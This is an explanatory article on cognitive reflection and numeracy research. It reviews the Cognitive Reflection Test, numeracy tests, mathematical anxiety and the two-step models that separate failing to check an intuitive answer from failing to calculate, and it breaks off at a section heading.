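# Does high mathematical ability protect against reasoning biases? Evidence from cognitive reflection and numeracy studies

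## Trick problems, numeracy and two kinds of error

Psychologists who study whether mathematical ability protects against reasoning errors often begin with the bat-and-ball problem. A shopper pays $1.10 in total for a bat and a ball. If the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, what is the price of the ball? The correct answer is 5 cents, which makes the bat $1.05. The most common answer is 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20.

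Anyone who can add can follow that correction, yet Pennycook and Ross (2016), in a commentary on *Cognitive reflection vs. calculation in decision making*, report that only 30.3% of the undergraduates in one sample gave the right answer. The wrong answers cluster on a single figure, whereas mistakes on an ordinary hard sum scatter over many values. Psychologists call an error that pulls many people in the same direction a bias, and they have described many such errors in judgments about probability, money and argument. Whether people who are good with numbers make fewer of these errors depends on the cause, since some people may be unable to do the sum and others may not notice that one is needed.

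### The Cognitive Reflection Test

The bat-and-ball problem is the first of three questions in the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT), which the decision researcher Shane Frederick introduced in 2005. The second is how long 100 machines would take to make 100 widgets if 5 machines take 5 minutes to make 5 widgets. The answer is 5 minutes, because each machine makes one widget in that time, though the matching numbers suggest 100. The third is how long a patch of lily pads takes to cover half a lake if it doubles in size every day and covers the whole lake in 48 days. The answer is 47 days, because the patch doubles on the last day, though halving 48 suggests 24.

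The figures 10, 100 and 24 are lures, wrong answers that come quickly to mind. In the bat-and-ball problem, if the ball costs *x* dollars, the bat costs *x* + 1.00, so 2*x* + 1.00 = 1.10 and *x* = 0.05. *Adieu Bias*, a paper on training people out of such mistakes, describes a common view that people read "$1.00 more than the ball" as "$1.00". They would then solve *x* + 1.00 = 1.10, which gives the lure of 10 cents.

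Frederick (2005), in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, contrasted these problems with finding the square root of 19,163 to two decimal places without a calculator. No number comes to mind. Reaching the answer, 138.43, takes a method and the patience to carry it through, and a person who lacks either is left with no answer. Mathematical training clearly helps with this problem, but it is less clear that it helps with the lily pad problem, since fewer than half of the MIT students who took Frederick's test solved all three questions.

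The contrast separates two kinds of error. An intuitive error repeats the lure, such as answering 100 minutes for the widgets. A computational error occurs when someone avoids the lure but works the problem out incorrectly. A few of Frederick's respondents answered 20, 500 or 1 for the widgets, which count as computational errors. Only computational errors are possible on the square root problem.

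Frederick also tried a version of the bat-and-ball problem without an attractive round number. A banana and a bagel cost 37 cents together, and the banana costs 13 cents more than the bagel. The algebra is the same (the bagel costs 12 cents), but respondents missed this problem far less often. This seems to be good evidence that the lure causes the errors, rather than the algebra. However, Sinayev and Peters (2015), in *Cognitive reflection vs. calculation in decision making*, point out that in a later experiment by other researchers, 58% of people answered problems of the banana-and-bagel type incorrectly. Some errors on the bat-and-ball problem may therefore come from ordinary difficulty with the calculation.

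The two labels are based on the answer a person gives, which is imperfect evidence of the thinking behind it. Someone may check 10 cents carefully, find nothing wrong with it and write it down. Meyer and Frederick found many such people in a set of 59 studies published in 2023. Byrd reports in *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later* that when the researchers told online participants that 10 cents was incorrect, nearly half of them gave it anyway. Researchers usually attribute an intuitive error to a failure to check, but it can also result from a check that went wrong.

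### Fast answers and slow checks

The usual explanation of the lure is a dual-process account. In its simplest form, fast, effortless thinking proposes an answer, which stands unless slower, effortful thinking examines and replaces it. In *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, Evans and Stanovich (2013) define the slow kind by its heavy use of working memory, the limited store that holds information while people work on it. Many writers call the fast kind System 1 and the slow kind System 2, but Evans and Stanovich now prefer Type 1 and Type 2 because the older names suggest two distinct systems in the brain.

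On this account, a person given the bat-and-ball problem first thinks of 10 cents, then either reports it or checks it against the terms of the problem. Someone who checks it and sees that the total comes to $1.20 must then find the right figure. Skill at arithmetic helps with that last step, but an engineer who writes down 10 cents without checking never gets that far, so her skill doesn't help her. Pennycook and Ross argue that people won't make full use of their ability unless they are willing to think a problem through, and that this willingness gains them nothing if they lack the ability.

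Mathematical ability may protect against intuitive errors as well as computational ones, which the argument above leaves out, because checking an intuitive answer takes arithmetic. To reject 10 cents, a person has to see that $1.00 + $0.10 + $0.10 does not make $1.10. Sinayev and Peters conclude that numeracy may matter both for noticing that the intuitive answer is wrong and for correcting it. People at ease with numbers may find the check so easy that they make it without deciding to.

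The simple account also makes it easy to equate fast thinking with error and slow thinking with truth, which Evans and Stanovich warn against. Slow thinking can still produce a wrong answer, and some people reach the correct answer of 5 cents with no sign of reflection, though psychologists dispute how often this happens. Others doubt that fast and slow thinking are different kinds of process. In *Cognitive Reflection Enhances Rationality Without Changing the Underlying Cognitive Processes*, Glöckner and Jekel (2026) gave 249 people a long series of choices that contained no lure, and found that one model of rapid, automatic processing best described both high and low scorers on the CRT. High scorers seemed to apply the same process more consistently. Whichever view is right, checking an answer is still distinct from calculating one, because a person can fail at either.

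### Numeracy, cognitive ability and cognitive reflection

Numeracy is the ability to understand and use numbers, especially probabilities and proportions, as measured by a test. The basic scales are short and easy. In one question from an 11-item scale that medical researchers often use, test-takers pick the biggest risk of getting a disease from 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10. UBC Sauder's *Numeracy*, a reference page from a Canadian business school, reproduces the question.

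Educated people find such questions too easy for the scale to tell them apart. In a sample of 300 people in Berlin, mostly current or former students, the average score was 9.7 out of 11. Cokely, Galesic and colleagues therefore wrote the harder, four-question Berlin Numeracy Test (*Measuring Risk Literacy*, 2012). One question describes a town of 1,000 people, 500 of whom sing in a choir. The singers include 100 men, and the non-singers include 300. What is the chance that a man picked at random sings in the choir? The town has 400 men and 100 of them sing, so the answer is 25%. Someone who divides 100 by 500 gets 20%, which is instead the share of singers who are men. About half of the Berlin sample solved this problem.

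Tests like these cover only a small part of mathematics, with no geometry or proofs. A high numeracy score is therefore not equivalent to a mathematics degree, though people with the degree are likely to score high.

Cognitive ability is broader still and means general intelligence, which researchers measure with IQ-type tests or approximate with scores on American college entrance exams such as the SAT. Studies in this field often use the Wonderlic, which has 50 questions and a 12-minute limit, and Raven's matrices, in which people complete abstract visual patterns and which depend little on schooling. An intelligent person may still do badly on a numeracy test because they lack what Keith Stanovich calls mindware, learned rules such as those of probability.

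Frederick designed the CRT to measure cognitive reflection, the ability or disposition to check the first answer that comes to mind instead of reporting it. Ability and disposition are different things, and much of the later argument is about which of them the test measures. Three arithmetic problems also cannot measure reflection alone, because, as Frederick granted, mathematical skill and reading comprehension surely help people to solve them. In *A reflection on cognitive reflection*, Erceg, Galić and Ružojčić (2020) found that largely the same traits account for scores on the CRT and on the Berlin test, although the Berlin questions have no lures. A high CRT score alone is therefore weak evidence that someone is reflective rather than good at arithmetic.

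### Correlations, controls and experimental designs

Most of the evidence consists of correlations. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that describes how closely two measures are related. At 1, a straight line predicts people's scores on one test perfectly from their scores on the other, while at 0 it doesn't help at all. With a correlation of 0.5, people who score one standard deviation above the mean on the first test score, on average, half a standard deviation above the mean on the second. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation that the two measures have in common, which in this case is a quarter.

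Cokely and colleagues found that the Berlin test correlated 0.56 with the CRT and 0.53 with Raven's matrices. In Frederick's data, the CRT correlated 0.46 with the SAT's mathematical section, 0.43 with the Wonderlic and 0.24 with the SAT's verbal section. So the tests overlap a good deal, but each also measures something the others don't. Correlations tend to be lower when the people in a sample are similar, and Frederick thought the differences he found were probably smaller than those in the general population because so many of his respondents came from selective universities.

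Because the abilities overlap, researchers often want to know whether one still predicts an outcome among people who are equal on another. Testing this statistically is called controlling for the other variable. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate it with 120 simulated summer days. Ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths have a correlation of 0.49 across these days because hot weather increases both. Controlling for temperature reduces the correlation to −0.02.

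Cokely and colleagues tested how well numeracy scales predict people's understanding of everyday information about risk, such as weather forecasts and claims about toothpaste. The Berlin test predicted this understanding with a strength of 0.34, which can be read much like a correlation. Controlling for Raven's matrices lowered the figure only to 0.31, and controlling for the CRT lowered it to 0.23. The figure for the older 11-item scale fell from 0.20 to 0.08 after controlling for the CRT, too small to distinguish from chance.

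When reflection predicts good judgment "after controlling for numeracy", some of that relationship may still be due to numeracy, because a control variable with a lot of measurement error removes only part of what it should. When Westfall and Yarkoni controlled for heat using people's rough ratings of how hot the day felt instead of thermometer readings, a correlation of 0.33 between ice cream and drowning remained. Short psychological tests also contain a lot of measurement error. Glöckner and Jekel list low reliability among the known faults of the three-question CRT, and the numeracy scales in the Berlin study fell below the usual standard for consistency between items. Larger samples make the problem worse because they make the leftover correlation more likely to be statistically significant.

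How an experimenter presents a problem also matters. Suppose a doctor tells some patients that 90 in 100 people survive an operation and tells others that 10 in 100 die. If more patients accept the operation after hearing the first wording, that is a framing effect, a change of choice when the same outcomes are described as gains instead of losses. Researchers can test for it by giving each person one version and comparing groups (a between-subjects design) or by giving each person both versions (a within-subjects design).

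Someone who reads both versions may notice that the descriptions match and then try to answer them alike, a prompt that is missing for someone who reads only one. The design can therefore determine whether a problem tests the ability to answer consistently or the tendency to notice, unprompted, that consistency matters. According to the British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss*, framing effects and several other classic biases are quite independent of intelligence in university samples when the design is between-subjects, meaning that each participant sees only one version.

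Both designs have problems. Greenwald (1976) notes in *Within-Subjects Designs* that practice and carry-over can distort answers when people see every version, but that seeing only one version is also a context. In a 1999 experiment, people who judged the size of the number 9 rated it larger than a separate group rated 221. Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2019), in *Illusory inconsistencies in judgment*, traced that result to the 1-to-10 rating scale and the instructions. An inconsistency between two groups therefore need not mean that any one person is confused.

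### Three possible answers

If ability protects people generally, numerate and intelligent people should make fewer errors wherever a right answer exists, with or without a hint that something needs working out. Glöckner and Jekel's experiment mildly supports this view, since high scorers on the CRT made better choices even though nothing in the problems was designed to mislead.

Ability might instead protect against only some errors. It would help people who have seen that a problem calls for calculation, but do little for those who have not. Stanovich and West (2008), in *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability*, report seven studies in which a large number of biases, including framing, were uncorrelated with cognitive ability. We would not see that pattern if ability protected against biases in general.

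Mathematical ability may also make some errors larger. In one experiment described on the UBC Sauder page, one group of highly numerate people rated a bet with no possible loss lower than another such group rated a worse bet that included a possible loss. Less numerate people rated the two bets equally. If that finding is sound, the highly numerate made the mistake because they compared the numbers, and people who drew less from the numbers avoided it.

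## How mathematically able people score on the Cognitive Reflection Test

Over 26 months from January 2003, Frederick gave the CRT to 3,428 people in 35 studies. Most were undergraduates at universities in the American Midwest and Northeast, who earned $8 for completing a 45-minute questionnaire. On average they solved 1.24 of the three problems. A third solved none and 17% solved all three. Scores varied widely from place to place.

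| Place | People | Mean score | None correct | All three correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) | 61 | 2.18 | 7% | 48% |
| Princeton University | 121 | 1.63 | 18% | 26% |
| Boston fireworks display | 195 | 1.53 | 24% | 26% |
| Carnegie Mellon University | 746 | 1.51 | 25% | 25% |
| Harvard University | 51 | 1.43 | 20% | 20% |
| University of Michigan, Ann Arbor | 1,267 | 1.18 | 31% | 14% |
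| Online studies | 525 | 1.10 | 39% | 13% |
| Bowling Green University | 52 | 0.87 | 50% | 12% |
| University of Michigan, Dearborn | 154 | 0.83 | 51% | 6% |
| Michigan State University | 118 | 0.79 | 49% | 6% |
| University of Toledo | 138 | 0.57 | 64% | 5% |

Students at MIT, a university known for mathematics and engineering, missed 27% of the three problems, even though these need only school arithmetic. They still did far better than Toledo students, who missed 81%. Only about four of the 61 people at MIT scored zero, compared with about 88 of the 138 at Toledo, so chance can't explain the gap.

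Small differences between these groups are less certain. The MIT sample had 61 people, so the share of similar MIT students who would solve all three problems could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 60%. The Harvard sample was 51 members of a student choir, 42 of them women, and women scored lower than men across Frederick's studies (1.03 against 1.47). If the same gap held at Harvard, an even mix of men and women would have averaged about 1.57 instead of 1.43. The picnickers at the Boston fireworks, who did slightly better than the choir, took the test in small groups of friends or family, and some may have discussed the answers even though they were asked not to.

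The table also doesn't measure mathematical ability. Selective universities choose students who are good at many things, so the gap between MIT and Toledo could reflect general intelligence, schooling or willingness to take a questionnaire seriously. The table doesn't separate lures from other wrong answers either. The scores alone don't establish that the MIT students' errors came from a failure to check, even though these students can surely solve 2*x* + 1.00 = 1.10.

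Results from later samples are similar overall to Frederick's. In *Cognitive Reflection Test* (2015), Brañas-Garza, Kujal and Lenkei combined 118 studies with 44,558 participants. Of these participants, 38% solved none of the three problems and 18% solved all three. The bat-and-ball problem was the hardest, with 32% correct, and the lily pad problem was the easiest, with 48%. After adjusting for sex and how researchers ran the test, students were about 14 percentage points more likely than non-students to solve the bat-and-ball problem, but no more likely to solve the widget problem.

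Paying people for correct answers made no detectable difference to their scores. This is some evidence against the idea that most people miss the problems through lack of effort, though Brañas-Garza and colleagues didn't know how much each study paid. People who already believe the answer is 10 cents may also see no reason to keep working on the problem, even for money.

### How closely scores follow mathematical ability

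Correlations between individuals' scores are better evidence about mathematical ability than differences between campuses. Among 434 respondents who reported their own SAT results, CRT scores had a correlation of 0.46 with scores on the mathematical section, so the two share about 21% of their variation. CRT scores share 18% of their variation with scores on the Wonderlic intelligence test, which 921 people took, and only 6% with scores on the SAT's verbal section.

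Mathematical ability and general intelligence both seem to contribute to CRT scores. The Wonderlic result raises the possibility that mathematics scores predict the CRT only because intelligent people do well on both. But a rough calculation from Frederick's correlations suggests that SAT mathematics would still correlate about 0.35 with the CRT among people with equal Wonderlic scores, and that the Wonderlic would correlate about 0.30 with the CRT among people with equal SAT mathematics scores. The calculation is rough because different groups of respondents took each pair of tests.

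The relationship is probably stronger in the wider population than these figures suggest. In Frederick's data, the average SAT mathematics score was 688 for men and 666 for women, out of a maximum of 800. Scores this high cover a narrow range, which lowers the correlation because a smaller share of the differences in people's test results is then due to mathematical ability.

Statisticians can estimate the size of this effect. If *r* is the correlation in the narrow group, and scores in the wider population spread *k* times as far, the correlation in the population is

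*rk* / √(1 + *r*²(*k*² − 1)),

provided that the relationship follows the same straight line, with the same scatter around it, at all levels of ability. Suppose that SAT scores spread one and a half times as far in the population as among Frederick's respondents. A correlation of 0.46 would then become about 0.61. The choice of 1.5 is only an illustration, but it shows that selective samples can hide a good deal.

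Measurement error also lowers correlations. In *Mathematical anxiety is linked to reduced cognitive reflection*, Morsanyi, Busdraghi and Primi (2014) gave 328 female psychology students in Florence the CRT and 30 questions on the mathematics needed for a statistics course. The correlation was 0.45, almost the same as Frederick's, though these researchers tested mathematical knowledge themselves. The reliability of the CRT, meaning the consistency of answers across its questions, was only 0.57 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.80 for the mathematics test. Dividing 0.45 by the square root of 0.57 × 0.80 gives an estimated correlation of about 0.67 between two error-free tests.

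*Sex Differences in Cognitive Reflection* (Otero, Martínez and colleagues, 2024) cites a meta-analysis with a similar figure, a best estimate of 0.62 for the correlation between cognitive reflection and numerical ability. It also cites correlations of 0.53 to 0.79 between cognitive reflection and tests of cognitive abilities. Meta-analytic estimates like these usually include a correction for measurement error, so the difference between 0.62 and Frederick's raw 0.46 doesn't show that the relationship has become stronger since 2005.

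The highest figure comes from a study that used longer tests, *Cognitive reflection is a distinct and measurable trait* (Meyer, Attali and colleagues, 2024). It was an adversarial collaboration, in which researchers who disagree design a study together. Yigal Attali and Maya Bar-Hillel had argued that the CRT is only a mathematics test, and Frederick was among those who disagreed. The researchers gave 4,407 people eight CRT-style problems and eight similarly difficult questions without strong lures, taken from the mathematical part of an American graduate entrance exam. In one of the CRT-style problems, a toaster costs $100 when it is 20% off, and people have to work out its full price. The correct answer is $125, which 37% of people gave, while 38% gave $120.

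Scores on the test of ordinary mathematics problems and the test of trick problems correlated 0.75, or 0.88 after correction for measurement error. People who are good at ordinary problems are therefore very likely to be good at trick problems too. A statistical model with two separate abilities still fitted the answers better than a model with one, so reflection may be partly a separate trait.

The researchers also told participants which of their answers were wrong and let them try again, which raised the average on the CRT-style problems from 2.7 to 3.9 out of eight. Participants thus corrected a little under a quarter of their errors. Since they no longer had to notice their mistakes themselves, many of the remaining errors probably reflect difficulty with the mathematics, although some people may not have tried very hard the second time.

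People with dyscalculia, a specific difficulty with numbers, provide a comparison at the low end of mathematical ability. *Academic anxiety and cognitive reflection in neurodivergence*, a 2025 study of a large international sample, found that dyscalculic students gave fewer correct answers on the CRT than other students but did not give more of the intuitive wrong answers. If that is right, poor numerical ability led them to other wrong answers instead. The result deserves only modest weight, because the study also found an odd advantage for dyslexic students that seemed to arise from an unusually low-scoring comparison group.

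### Mathematical anxiety

Mathematical knowledge doesn't explain all the differences in CRT scores. In Frederick's data, men scored higher on the CRT than women with the same SAT mathematics scores, and women did slightly better on the Wonderlic. Otero and colleagues pooled results from 66,109 people and found that men scored 0.39 standard deviations higher than women on numerical versions of the test. Earlier studies had found no significant difference on verbal versions, which use trick questions that need no arithmetic.

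One possible explanation is mathematical anxiety, the tension and apprehension some people feel when they face mathematics. Women report it more often than men. People with this anxiety tend to answer arithmetic problems quickly and accept wrong answers, even implausible ones. Morsanyi and colleagues therefore suspected that it might make people less likely to check an intuitive but wrong answer.

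Among their Florentine students, those with more mathematical anxiety did somewhat worse on the CRT (a correlation of −0.20). General test anxiety had almost no relationship with the scores (−0.05). Students with more mathematical anxiety also knew a little less mathematics, but that explained only part of the difference. The reported figures imply a correlation of about −0.14 among students with equal mathematical knowledge, which means anxiety would account for about 2% of the variation in their scores. In a second study, of 184 secondary school students in Tuscany, CRT scores again had a correlation of −0.20 with anxiety, and a correlation of 0.29 with mathematics grades. Anxiety seems to matter, but much less than mathematical knowledge.

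The researchers next investigated how anxiety might impair performance. One theory is that worried thoughts take up working memory, leaving less for the problem. To imitate this, they asked some of 89 students at a British university to memorise a pattern of three or four dots in a grid, solve a problem and then reproduce the pattern. Others solved the problems without this task. The test had eight CRT-style questions, each with three options: the correct answer, the lure and a wrong answer that nobody had given in earlier trials.

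Students who had to remember the dots scored lower, and so did students with high mathematical anxiety, by a similar amount. Remembering the dots lowered scores about equally for more and less anxious students. Highly anxious students averaged 2.33 correct answers out of eight, below the 2.67 expected from guessing at random, while less anxious students averaged 3.26. Students chose the third option only 3.5% of the time, so nearly all their errors came from choosing the lure. The correct answer was always on the screen, and students only had to check it against the problem. Filling up working memory therefore seems to make people worse at rejecting a lure, not just at calculating the right answer.

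The experiment supports a causal claim about working memory because the researchers decided who had to remember the dots. It can't support a causal claim about anxiety, which they only measured. Remembering dots lowered scores without making students feel more anxious, which is some evidence that poor reflection doesn't cause anxiety, but a third factor could still cause both.

Anxious students spent about 17 seconds on each problem, compared with about 23 for calmer students, while having to remember the dots made no difference to speed. Anxious students may have scored lower because they rushed, but among the 31 students who had no dots to remember, those who took longer did not score reliably higher.

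### Prior exposure to the questions

The bat-and-ball problem is now famous and its answer is easy to find online, so someone who has seen it before may write 5 cents from memory. If mathematically able people are more likely than others to have met such puzzles in class or in books, their familiarity with the puzzles could be mistaken for ability.

The test's fame can't explain much of Frederick's table, since he collected those scores before he published the test. Fame hasn't obviously raised scores since then either. The share of people who solved all three problems was 17% in his data and 18% in the studies that Brañas-Garza and colleagues pooled. Within those studies, which ran up to 2014, the share rose by about one percentage point a year, but the trend became much weaker when the researchers left out studies from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people take surveys for small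 payments and may see the same question many times.

Studies of individuals do find that people familiar with the test score higher. In *A limitation of the Cognitive Reflection Test* (2016), previous experience with the task explained 3.06% of the variation in scores, compared with 4.62% for highest educational qualification, the best predictor in that sample. The association with familiarity is therefore small, but not negligible compared with that of education. It is also unclear whether familiarity itself raises scores, because people who enjoy puzzles may both seek them out and solve them well.

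The test can still be useful for comparing people even if familiarity with the problems raises scores. If familiarity raised everyone's score by the same amount, correlations with other measures would not change. Bialek and Pennycook (2017), in *The cognitive reflection test is robust to multiple exposures*, examined six studies with about 2,500 participants and found that people who remembered the problems scored higher, but that the test predicted other measures just as well, possibly because most people who take it never learn whether they were right. Someone who answered 10 cents without a second thought has little reason to change the answer the next time.

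Other evidence is less reassuring about prior exposure to the test. *The Behavioural Reflection Test* (2026) cites a version of the CRT with altered numbers that correlated more strongly with related measures than the original did, as one would expect if some people were reciting the original answers. But changing the numbers may not fully solve the problem. In three studies with 3,660 participants, *Upon Repeated Reflection* (2019) found that the time people had spent on Mechanical Turk affected their answers both to the bat-and-ball problem and to problems that resembled it. People who remember that there is a catch still have to do the new calculation, but they no longer have to notice unprompted that their first answer needs checking.

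## Separating failure to check from failure to calculate

The usual CRT score is the number of correct answers, so a person who answers 10 cents to the bat-and-ball problem gets the same score as a person who answers 1 cent, although only 10 cents is the lure. Böckenholt (2012) and Campitelli and Gerrans (2014) published mathematical models that use the difference between lure answers and other wrong answers to estimate how often people give the lure and how often they avoid it but miscalculate.

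Both models have two steps. A person first thinks of the lure and either reports it or avoids it. Anyone who avoids it then tries to work out the answer, and either succeeds or ends up with some other wrong number. A correct answer requires success at both steps, so

P(correct) = P(lure avoided) × P(correct given lure avoided).

The last term is the chance of calculating correctly. Sinayev and Peters adopted Böckenholt's version and coded each answer to fit it. An answer of 10 cents scores 0 on avoiding the lure and gets no score on calculation, because on this account the person never tried to calculate. An answer of 5 cents scores 1 on both. Any other answer scores 1 on avoiding the lure and 0 on calculation.

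### The bat-and-ball problem in numbers

In Sinayev and Peters's first study, 78% of people gave the lure, 14% gave the correct answer and 8% made another error. Of the 22% who avoided the lure, about 64% (14/22) were correct.

If everyone who avoided the lure had calculated correctly, while everyone else still answered 10 cents, success would have risen from 14% to only 22%. If everyone had avoided the lure and 64% of them had calculated correctly, success would have risen to 64%. Far more people therefore fail this problem by answering 10 cents than by miscalculating.

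The 64% figure holds only if people who gave the lure would calculate as well as those who avoided it. They probably wouldn't, because Sinayev and Peters found a correlation of 0.40 between the ability to check and the ability to calculate. Their model gives a person of average ability a 58% chance of calculating correctly. The second-chance experiment by Meyer and colleagues suggests an even lower figure. Their participants corrected only about 23% of their errors on similar problems after learning which answers were wrong. If the 78% who gave the lure had done the same, about 32% of the whole sample would have solved the bat-and-ball problem. That is still well above the 22% who would have solved it if everyone who avoided the lure had calculated correctly.

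More than a third of the people who avoided the lure in this study (8 out of every 22) still got the answer wrong. This conflicts with Frederick's view that calculation is barely an obstacle. He wrote that catching the error is "tantamount to solving the problem".

However, some of those 8 may have solved the problem but reported the wrong item, since one common answer in this group was 105, the price of the bat in cents. Results also vary between samples. In *A limitation of the Cognitive Reflection Test*, 28.3% of people were correct, 68.1% gave the lure and only 2.3% made another error. About 92% of those who did not give the lure were therefore correct, so Frederick's remark describes that sample well.

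It describes some problems better than others, too. Sinayev and Peters used three newer problems alongside the bat and ball and the lily pads:

- Jerry has both the 15th highest and the 15th lowest mark in his class. The class has 29 students, but many people answer 30 or 15.
- A man pays $60 for a pig and gets $70 for it, then buys it again for $80 and gets $90. He makes $20, but many people answer $10.
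- Simon's $8,000 of shares fall by 50% and then rise by 75%. He ends with $7,000, but many people think he has gained.

| Problem | Gave the lure | Correct | Other error | Avoided the lure | Correct among those who avoided it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bat and ball | 78% | 14% | 8% | 22% | 64% |
| Lily pads | 54% | 29% | 17% | 46% | 63% |
| Jerry's class | 67% | 18% | 15% | 33% | 55% |
| Pig | 43% | 31% | 26% | 57% | 54% |
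| Shares | 43% | 47% | 10% | 57% | 82% |

On the pig problem, perfect calculation would raise success to 57% and perfect avoidance of the lure would raise it to about 54%, so the two obstacles are about equally serious. The shares problem looks easy to calculate partly because it was multiple choice, so anyone who rejected the lure could guess between the two remaining options.

### What the two-step models assume

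The multiplication would work for any problem with one popular wrong answer. It doesn't show that people think of the lure first and then decide whether to keep it. Researchers have to test that assumption in other ways, such as by timing people's first answers. Someone who sees the algebra at once and never thinks of 10 cents, or who types a number at random, counts as having avoided the lure. Someone who checks 10 cents badly and keeps it counts as having failed to avoid it.

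There is better evidence for two separate steps in how individuals perform across several problems. Böckenholt's model gives each person two abilities, one for avoiding lures and one for calculating, and gives each problem a level of difficulty at each step:

log odds of avoiding the lure = ability to avoid lures − difficulty of avoiding this lure

log odds of calculating correctly = ability to calculate − difficulty of this calculation

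Sinayev and Peters found that a model with separate abilities for avoiding lures and for calculating fitted their data much better than a model with one ability for both, even after a penalty for its extra complexity. If there were only one ability, people who were good at avoiding lures would be equally good at calculating.

Böckenholt also found that self-described morning types avoided more lures in the morning than in the evening, and evening types showed the opposite pattern, but neither group's calculation changed with the time of day. We would expect this if avoiding a lure depends on alertness and calculation depends more on lasting skill.

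People in Sinayev and Peters's sample differed more in their ability to calculate than in their ability to avoid lures (the standard deviations were 2.1 and 1.2 on the log-odds scale). Lures cause most of the errors on the bat-and-ball problem, but if nearly everyone is vulnerable to them, differences in calculation could still account for much of the difference between people's scores.

### Which step predicts better decisions

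People with high CRT scores tend to do better on other tests of judgment, and researchers had usually attributed this to reflection. Toplak and colleagues had found that the CRT predicts performance on bias tasks better than intelligence tests do, but they did not control for numeracy. Sinayev and Peters scored checking and calculation separately to see which accounted for the better performance.

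For their first study they recruited 1,413 American adults, with a median age of 49, by sampling postal addresses. Participants solved the five CRT problems and six ordinary numeracy questions online. They also estimated the chances, from 0 to 100%, that various things would happen to them, and the researchers looked for three kinds of inconsistency in the estimates:

- Opposite events should add up to 100%. A person who gives an 80% chance of driving without an accident for five years and a 40% chance of having one is inconsistent. The researchers counted a pair as inconsistent if the total was at least 10 points off.
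- A specific event can't be more likely than a general one that includes it. Going to the dentist to fill a cavity can't be more likely than going for any reason.
- An event can't be more likely to happen in the next year than in the next five years.

Among the 1,225 people who completed the whole study, those who calculated better on the CRT made fewer inconsistent estimates of all three kinds, after controlling for demographic differences. Avoiding the lure did not predict any of the three once the analysis included calculation. Numeracy also predicted the first two kinds of inconsistency, and it fully accounted for the relationship between calculation and the second kind.

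People who avoided the lure tended to show less of the first kind of inconsistency. The correlation was −0.20, close to the −0.25 for calculation. But people who avoid lures also tend to calculate well, and among people equal in calculation, avoiding the lure did not reliably predict consistency.

All these relationships were weak. The full set of predictors, including the demographic ones, explained 9% of the variation in the first kind of inconsistency, 7% in the second and 1% in the third. The measures were also unreliable. The first had a reliability of 0.43, and one of the other two had a reliability of only 0.04, so a person's score on one pair of estimates barely predicted their score on the next. Sinayev and Peters acknowledged that these results needed replication.

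Their second study used answers from 1,478 members of another American survey panel, who had taken the CRT in 2006, before it was well known. It repeated the probability estimates and added several tasks. Participants answered 14 true-or-false questions and rated their confidence in each answer. They chose between getting their survey payment immediately and getting 10% more ten days later. They also made ten choices between a safer and a riskier gamble, and the researchers played out one of these choices for real money.

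In one pair of gambles, the safer one offered a 90% chance of $2.00 and otherwise $1.60, while the riskier one offered a 90% chance of $3.85 and otherwise $0.10. The safer gamble pays $1.96 on average and the riskier one about $3.48, so someone who wants the highest average payoff should choose the riskier one. When the chance of the larger prize is only 10%, the safer gamble pays more on average.

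Sinayev and Peters combined seven measures of bias from these tasks into one score and added possible explanations to the analysis one at a time. After demographic differences, non-numerical intelligence tests explained an additional 2% of the variation in bias. Avoiding the lure added 0.4%, just short of statistical significance. Calculation then added 1% and numeracy another 2%. Once calculation was included, avoiding the lure no longer predicted bias, even though it had been added earlier and so was credited with any variation that both could explain.

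The researchers also asked about five financial outcomes, such as having retirement savings, paying off credit cards in full and avoiding payday lenders. Of the three abilities, only numeracy predicted these outcomes after accounting for demographic differences and intelligence. The model predicted that 78.5% of a person's outcomes would be good if they answered one of the six numeracy questions correctly, compared with 85.0% if they answered five correctly.

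In the second study, about 24% of participants gave the lure on every CRT problem and so had no calculation score. Sinayev and Peters gave them a zero, so failing to avoid lures also lowered their calculation scores. This may have shifted some of the predictive power of avoiding lures to calculation. The researchers got nearly the same results when they estimated the missing scores from numeracy, education, income and sex, but numeracy is one of the abilities they were trying to separate from reflection. The combined bias score also had low reliability (0.37).

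The choice of tasks also favoured numeracy. Participants had to give percentages that added up, match their confidence to a percentage of correct answers, and compare gambles with different odds. Skill with numbers very likely helps with these tasks.

Controlling for numeracy can also hide part of reflection's effect. Noticing that 10 cents is wrong requires addition, and in the first study numeracy correlated 0.46 with avoiding the lure, not much less than its correlation of 0.57 with calculation. If numerate people catch more errors because they find checking easy, an analysis that holds numeracy constant doesn't count that benefit as an effect of checking. Sinayev and Peters's results show that avoiding the lure added little information beyond numeracy and calculation, but not that noticing an error is unimportant.

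### The case for a separate disposition

Pennycook and Ross objected that Sinayev and Peters had compared two abilities and left out willingness to think. Paying people for their choices encourages everyone to think, which reduces differences in willingness. Sinayev and Peters had suggested that this might explain some of their results. Pennycook and Ross argued that a better test would use judgments people make without payment or any other prompt to reflect.

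A reanalysis used data from a 2014 study of religious belief, traditional moral values and moral judgments based on disgust, none of which involves arithmetic. With the same scoring of the CRT, people who avoided more lures were less religious, held less traditional values and made fewer judgments based on disgust. The coefficients were −0.18, −0.20 and −0.23 after controlling for calculation, numeracy and demographic differences. The coefficients for calculation were all between −0.02 and 0.05, and neither calculation nor numeracy significantly predicted any of the three outcomes.

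Sinayev and Peters found the reverse. However, Erceg and colleagues list the 2014 study among several in which the measure of numeracy may have been too narrow or too unreliable to be a proper control. Westfall and Yarkoni illustrated this measurement problem with people's rough ratings of heat. This problem doesn't explain the whole pattern, because if avoiding lures only reflected numeracy, the calculation score should have predicted the outcomes too. But the calculation score is also a crude measure, since it comes from three problems.

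The reanalysis gives good reason to think that the CRT measures something besides numeracy, but it is no evidence that whatever else the test measures prevents errors, because none of the three outcomes has a correct answer. Pennycook and Ross accept that willingness to think may not matter for most everyday decisions and that dual-process theorists have paid too little attention to numeracy.

### Mathematics problems without lures

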